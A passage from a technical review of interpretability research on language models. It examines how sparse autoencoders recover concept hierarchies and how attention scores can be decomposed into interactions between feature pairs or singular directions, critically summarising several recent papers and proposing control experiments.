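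In their model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is specific to the child and α is the size of the specific part. All these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose k children are active at once and each active latent costs λ. A latent for every child gives perfect reconstruction at a cost of λk. A single latent for the parent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

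λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With one active child there is no threshold, because the parent alone saves nothing. A token such as "duck" usually names one kind of bird, so this sort of collapse seems less likely for its activation than for one that summarises a list of birds.

Neither strategy preserves the hierarchy, because one has no latents for the children and the other has none for the parent. A dictionary with v and every rᵢ would preserve it, but would need k + 1 active latents. Under this objective, its loss is therefore always higher than that of a dictionary with one latent per child, however weak the sparsity pressure.

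In simulations, the formula predicted the transition point to within about 5% in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulations compared the same quantities as the formula. Trained top-k SAEs are a better test. In 12 of 16 settings, their transition occurred within one step of the predicted number of active latents.

Zhang and colleagues then tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on families of nouns from WordNet. They measured the gap between how closely the SAE's directions matched the parent and how closely they matched its children, and expected it to be smaller in families with a higher predicted threshold. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the rank correlation between the predicted threshold and the gap was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. When they replaced the true siblings with words from other families, none of 500 attempts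 produced correlations this strong.

This is evidence of family structure in the dictionary, but weak evidence for the formula. The test compares families in SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, so it doesn't vary the sparsity pressure. It also substitutes family size for the number of active children. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, which failed with a correlation of +0.41 when they had required −0.6 or lower. They developed the successful measures afterwards, with a different one for each layer.

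They also rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents nearly coincide. But according to Chanin and colleagues, hedging affects both directions equally, so their similarity doesn't rule it out.

### Model, objective or data?

The model's own organisation, the SAE's training objective and its training data all influence the recovered tree. Different SAEs trained on the same activations give different hierarchies, and Grandien and colleagues found that the SAEs' strengths and weaknesses were similar across the three image models. They therefore attribute the difficulties mainly to how researchers train SAEs. The content of a hierarchy can still depend on the model. On CLIP, one SAE grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", presumably because captions use the same word for both. The data matter too, because a parent is often defined as a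 latent that is active wherever its child is, and latents for two unrelated topics that always occur together would also meet that condition.

One control would be to train the same SAE on a model with random weights, using the same texts. A Tree SAE will assign parents there too, just as the minimum spanning tree always yielded a parse. If these links are as common and coherent as those in the trained model, they must come from the objective or the texts. A second control would be to change the texts but keep the trained model and the objective. Links that reflect the model should still appear when, for example, ducks are much rarer or are mentioned in different contexts.

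Neither control shows that the model uses the hierarchy. Showing this requires intervening on parent and child separately. Zhang and colleagues added a family's parent direction to the activations of Pythia-160M, which raised the score of the parent category's name. Reversing the direction lowered it. But the direction for the children had the same median effect, so the experiment can't distinguish a parent from its children.

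A more specific test is to delete one latent at a time at the word "duck" and then ask the model questions about ducks. If the SAE has separated the two levels and the model uses them, deleting "bird" should impair answers about feathers and eggs more than answers about quacking, and deleting "duck" should do the opposite. If "duck" has absorbed "bird", the "bird" latent is inactive at this word, so deleting it will change nothing, while deleting "duck" will impair both kinds of answer.

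## Are relations better sought in attention than in single activations?

It may make more sense to look for relations between tokens in attention scores than in single activations. An ordinary SAE reads only one position at a time. It could show that the category "bird" includes "duck", because both can apply to a single token. But "Bob" and "London" are separate tokens, so at best it can recover the information in each token's activation that lets it match the other. Attention makes the comparison, as when the fact-lookup transformer matched the address in a question with the addresses at the commas.

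### A score as a sum over pairs of latents

A head's score for positions i and j is the inner product of the query W_Q xᵢ and the key W_K xⱼ, divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

Suppose an SAE describes both vectors, and zₘ(i) is the value of latent m at position i. Multiplying the latent's decoder direction by W_Q gives its contribution to a query, qₘ, and multiplying it by W_K gives its contribution to a key, kₘ. The score is then

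score(i, j) = Σₘₙ zₘ(i) zₙ(j) (qₘ · kₙ)/√d + bias terms

The bias terms come from the SAE's offset, and the SAE's reconstruction error adds further terms. Terms that depend only on the query shift the scores of all keys equally, so the softmax cancels them. The formula also omits the position encoding used in models such as Llama, which makes each pair's weight depend on the distance between the tokens.

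Suppose the text is "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Bob live?" and two latents are active at the last token, "wants a city" and "wants the second group". The relevant latents at the earlier tokens are "city" and "second group". Every active latent has the value 1. The pair "wants a city" and "city" has a weight of 3, the pair "wants the second group" and "second group" has a weight of 4, and the other two pairs have a weight of 0. If the head could attend only to the four names, the result would be as follows.

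| Token | City term | Second-group term | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5% |
| London | 3 | 4 | 7 | 94% |

The second-group term detects a relation between two positions. The "second group" latent at "London" is active whatever the question asks, but the product is positive only if the question also asks about the second group. The term shows that "London" is in the group the question asks about, but doesn't show that anyone lives there. A question about Alice would need another pair of latents, for the first group.

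In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated such pair weights for SAEs on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, without running the models on any text. They looked for query specialists, latents that would give more than 95% of their attention in some head to ten other latents, and found some at every depth. Deleting a specialist nearly always changed the head's attention more than deleting a similar latent that wasn't a specialist, and the median effect was at least 43 times as large. The weights therefore predict which latents steer attention. But Liu and Deng deleted one latent at a time, so they didn't test particular pairs. In the example, deleting "wants the second group" should reduce attention to "London" but leave the head's preference for cities intact.

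In Gemma-2, latents that clearly promote a coherent group of words tended to have lower attention scores than other latents. Keeping only the latents with an obvious meaning might therefore discard many that matter for attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains attention by interactions between features. It adds these interactions to attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output on a given prompt.

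### Too many pairs to list

An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 268 million pairs of latents for every attention head. If 50 latents are active at each of two tokens, only 2,500 pairs matter there, but a general description of the head would have to cover all 268 million. An early attempt from 2024 used sparse dictionaries for queries and keys and learned a mask to remove pairs with little effect on the attention pattern.

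In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turned pairs of input latents into readable rules. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for the pairs that activate each output latent. For each output latent, they took the 100 key latents that promote it most and, for each key latent, the 100 query latents that attend to it most, which gave them 10,000 pairs to rank.

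The simplest rules are skip-grams. For example, one latent in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 such rules describe most latents well, although less well in later layers. They tested whether the rules could predict if a latent was active, using texts that activated it most for half of the cases and texts that didn't activate it at all for the other half. This is easier than predicting its behaviour on ordinary text, where many activations are weak.

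A skip-gram match also doesn't show that two words are grammatically linked. "If it rains, we stay in. We ate and then left" satisfies a rule that looks for "If" followed later by "then", although the two words are unrelated here. To detect the grammatical link, a rule would need latents that distinguish an "If" that is paired with "then" from one that isn't.

Some rules depend on the absence of a word. One latent responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but less so if "twitter" also appears, because that word draws attention away from "://". When Friedman and colleagues inserted such distracting words into texts, the activations of first-layer latents fell. It is unclear how common these rules are. In the abstract, they report them for more than a quarter of features, but in the results section they find a potential distractor for most skip-gram features. Either way, anyone who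 looks only at the texts that activate a latent most can easily miss these rules.

### A few directions per head

Most pairs of latents can't have much influence on the attention score, or the head wouldn't work. GPT-2 small's heads have 64 dimensions. If the latents' contributions to queries and keys were random vectors of length one, the inner product of a typical pair would be about 0.125 in size. With 50 active latents at each token, the sum of the 2,500 inner products would typically be about 6 in size, enough to obscure a genuine match with an inner product of 1. W_Q and W_K must therefore suppress most latents.

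Singular value decomposition is a way to find what they keep. It writes the combined matrix as

W_QᵀW_K = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

where the uₖ are perpendicular directions for the query side, the vₖ are perpendicular directions for the key side and σₖ is the strength of each pair. The score becomes a sum of at most 64 terms, each proportional to (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ), instead of hundreds of millions.

These directions are useful for interpretation only if they coincide with the model's features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) first studied this with a toy model that compressed 20 features into ten dimensions. They trained its attention head to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. The head's leading singular vectors aligned with these two features. In a larger version, 20 pairs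 of features aligned with 20 pairs of singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also proved that the alignment is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Intuitively, the head has to give a high score to the right pair and low scores to all others, so it does best by responding only to those two directions. In the toy model, alignment stayed fairly good when the features were about as unevenly spread as SAE latents in GPT-2.

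In a real language model, we don't know the true features. Franco and colleagues therefore tested whether a few terms of the sum explain why a head attends to a token, as they should if singular vectors align with features. They used prompts such as "Ann and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ann". In Pythia-160M, one to four terms typically accounted for a head's preference for a token over the average alternative. The terms became sparser during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping their strengths removed the sparsity, so a few large singular values can't explain it. In GPT-2, a few terms were also enough in most cases.

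The count of terms is the smallest number whose sum reaches the total, so it somewhat understates how many matter. If the terms are 5, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 4 and the count is 1, although the other three terms are substantial. The comparison with rotated vectors used a different measure that doesn't have this problem. But sparsity alone doesn't show what a direction represents, and Franco and colleagues did not directly examine features in real models. They acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions shared by many features.

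Two related papers use low-dimensional signals to trace communication between attention heads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identifies features that heads in GPT-2 use to communicate on the same kind of task. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding the features that cause a head to attend to a token.

### Testing a match chosen in advance

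Instead of decomposing a head and then interpreting the parts, researchers can start with a relation and look for the directions that detect it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing two sets of keys. For each query q, they take a key k₊ that matches it in the respect of interest and a key k₋ that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Averaged over many examples, the difference is

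ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

Anything the two sets of keys share cancels out in ΔC. Its singular vectors give the query and key directions that detect the match, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the match takes up.

Lee and colleagues checked the method on single attention heads trained to match two known variables. It recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough room for both variables, but with less room the variables overlapped and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

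They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One task stated which box each of nine items was in, with statements such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked where one of the items was. The model can find the box by the item's place in the list or by the item's name, two mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described. In Llama's heads, the place in the list usually took up two or three dimensions and the name nine or ten.

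Lee and colleagues tested these directions by swapping the components along them between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping only the place components or only the name components moved some attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The method also worked for heads that pick out the items in one category from a list, such as all the fruits. Each of five categories had a single direction, and swapping the components along these directions moved part of the attention from one category to another.

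This is the most direct evidence that a head detects a specified relation through particular directions, because the experimenters chose the relation in advance and then changed the match. But they measured the effect on attention, not on the model's answer. The method also finds only contrasts that someone has thought to define, a limitation SAEs were meant to overcome. When Lee and colleagues divided one head's scores into parts for place, name and everything else, the last part was not zero, so the directions don't explain the whole score even for the relations tested. The part for place also favoured a wrong box, an error that may not show in the final attention weights.

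### Dictionaries of differences

Wattenberg and Viégas suggested another way to look at two positions: training a dictionary on the differences between token vectors. Encouraged by evidence that such differences encode grammatical links, they asked whether the dictionary would also contain "relation features" for other relations.

Subtracting one token's activation from another's removes whatever the two tokens share, such as the topic of the text. If one layer has marked the duck as higher than the capybara, the difference contains this directly. But it also contains everything else that distinguishes the two tokens, so an SAE might learn latents for "duck" and "minus capybara" but none for "on".

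Subtraction is even less suitable for matching tags. If "Bob" and "London" carry the same tag, subtraction cancels it, so a match appears only as the absence of a tag difference. For unrelated tokens, the tags leave a difference that varies from pair to pair. An SAE's latents respond to directions that are present, so none of them would represent a match. Attention is better suited to this kind of relation because it uses a dot product, which is large when two tags are similar.

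Choosing the pairs is also a problem, because a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 of them and most aren't related in any interesting way. One could train only on pairs that some head links strongly, but this assumes that strong links are the important ones.

### A strong link can carry little

An attention weight only scales what the head copies from a token, so the token with the largest weight often isn't the one that most affects the head's output. If the value matrix W_V maps a token's vector close to zero, a weight of 0.9 on that token has almost no effect, and another token with a weight of 0.1 may determine the output.

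The features that determine where a head attends can also differ from those it copies. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an output latent that is active when the previous word is an adjective. The head may attend to that word because of its position and then copy the fact that it is an adjective, in which case the pair term would detect only "previous word".

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained models to remove attention links that don't matter. They gave each link a gate that is either open or closed and penalised the expected number of open gates, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

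The remaining links were easier to trace. Draye and colleagues replaced the activations of heads or links and measured how many they had to leave unchanged to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that required copying a letter, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads and the original needed 61. Across tasks, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals.

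In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence that features for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The keys at "large" depended on features for both "opposite" and "large". Information about the relation had apparently reached the token "large" before these heads attended to it, so the link between "large" and the last token doesn't by itself show how the model identified the relation.

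These results show that a model can do nearly as well with far fewer links, but the original model may work differently, because further training can move computation that was spread over many heads into a few. Draye and colleagues measured the size of the circuits but did not test whether the surviving links correspond to grammatical relations or bindings. Comparing the links with annotated sentences would show whether sparsity makes such relations visible or only leaves the most efficient routes for copying information.

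### A match need not be stored

Even when a match determines where a head attends, later layers may have no record of the match. In the example with Bob, they can use the city that the head copied. To use the match itself, they would need a head that also copied the tag, or they would have to repeat the comparison.

A pair term can therefore show that one head computes a relation without showing that the model represents it anywhere else. For relations that depend on the text, such as syntax and binding, there may be no other representation to find. Attention tells us less about facts learned in training, because the subject's own vector can already contain them.

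An intervention could show whether the model uses the match for anything besides setting attention weights. An experimenter would record all the attention weights while the model answers the question about Bob, then run it again with the weights fixed at those values and the second-group components deleted from both tokens. If the model still answers "London", it used the match only to set the weights. If the answer changes, later computations also depend on the tags.
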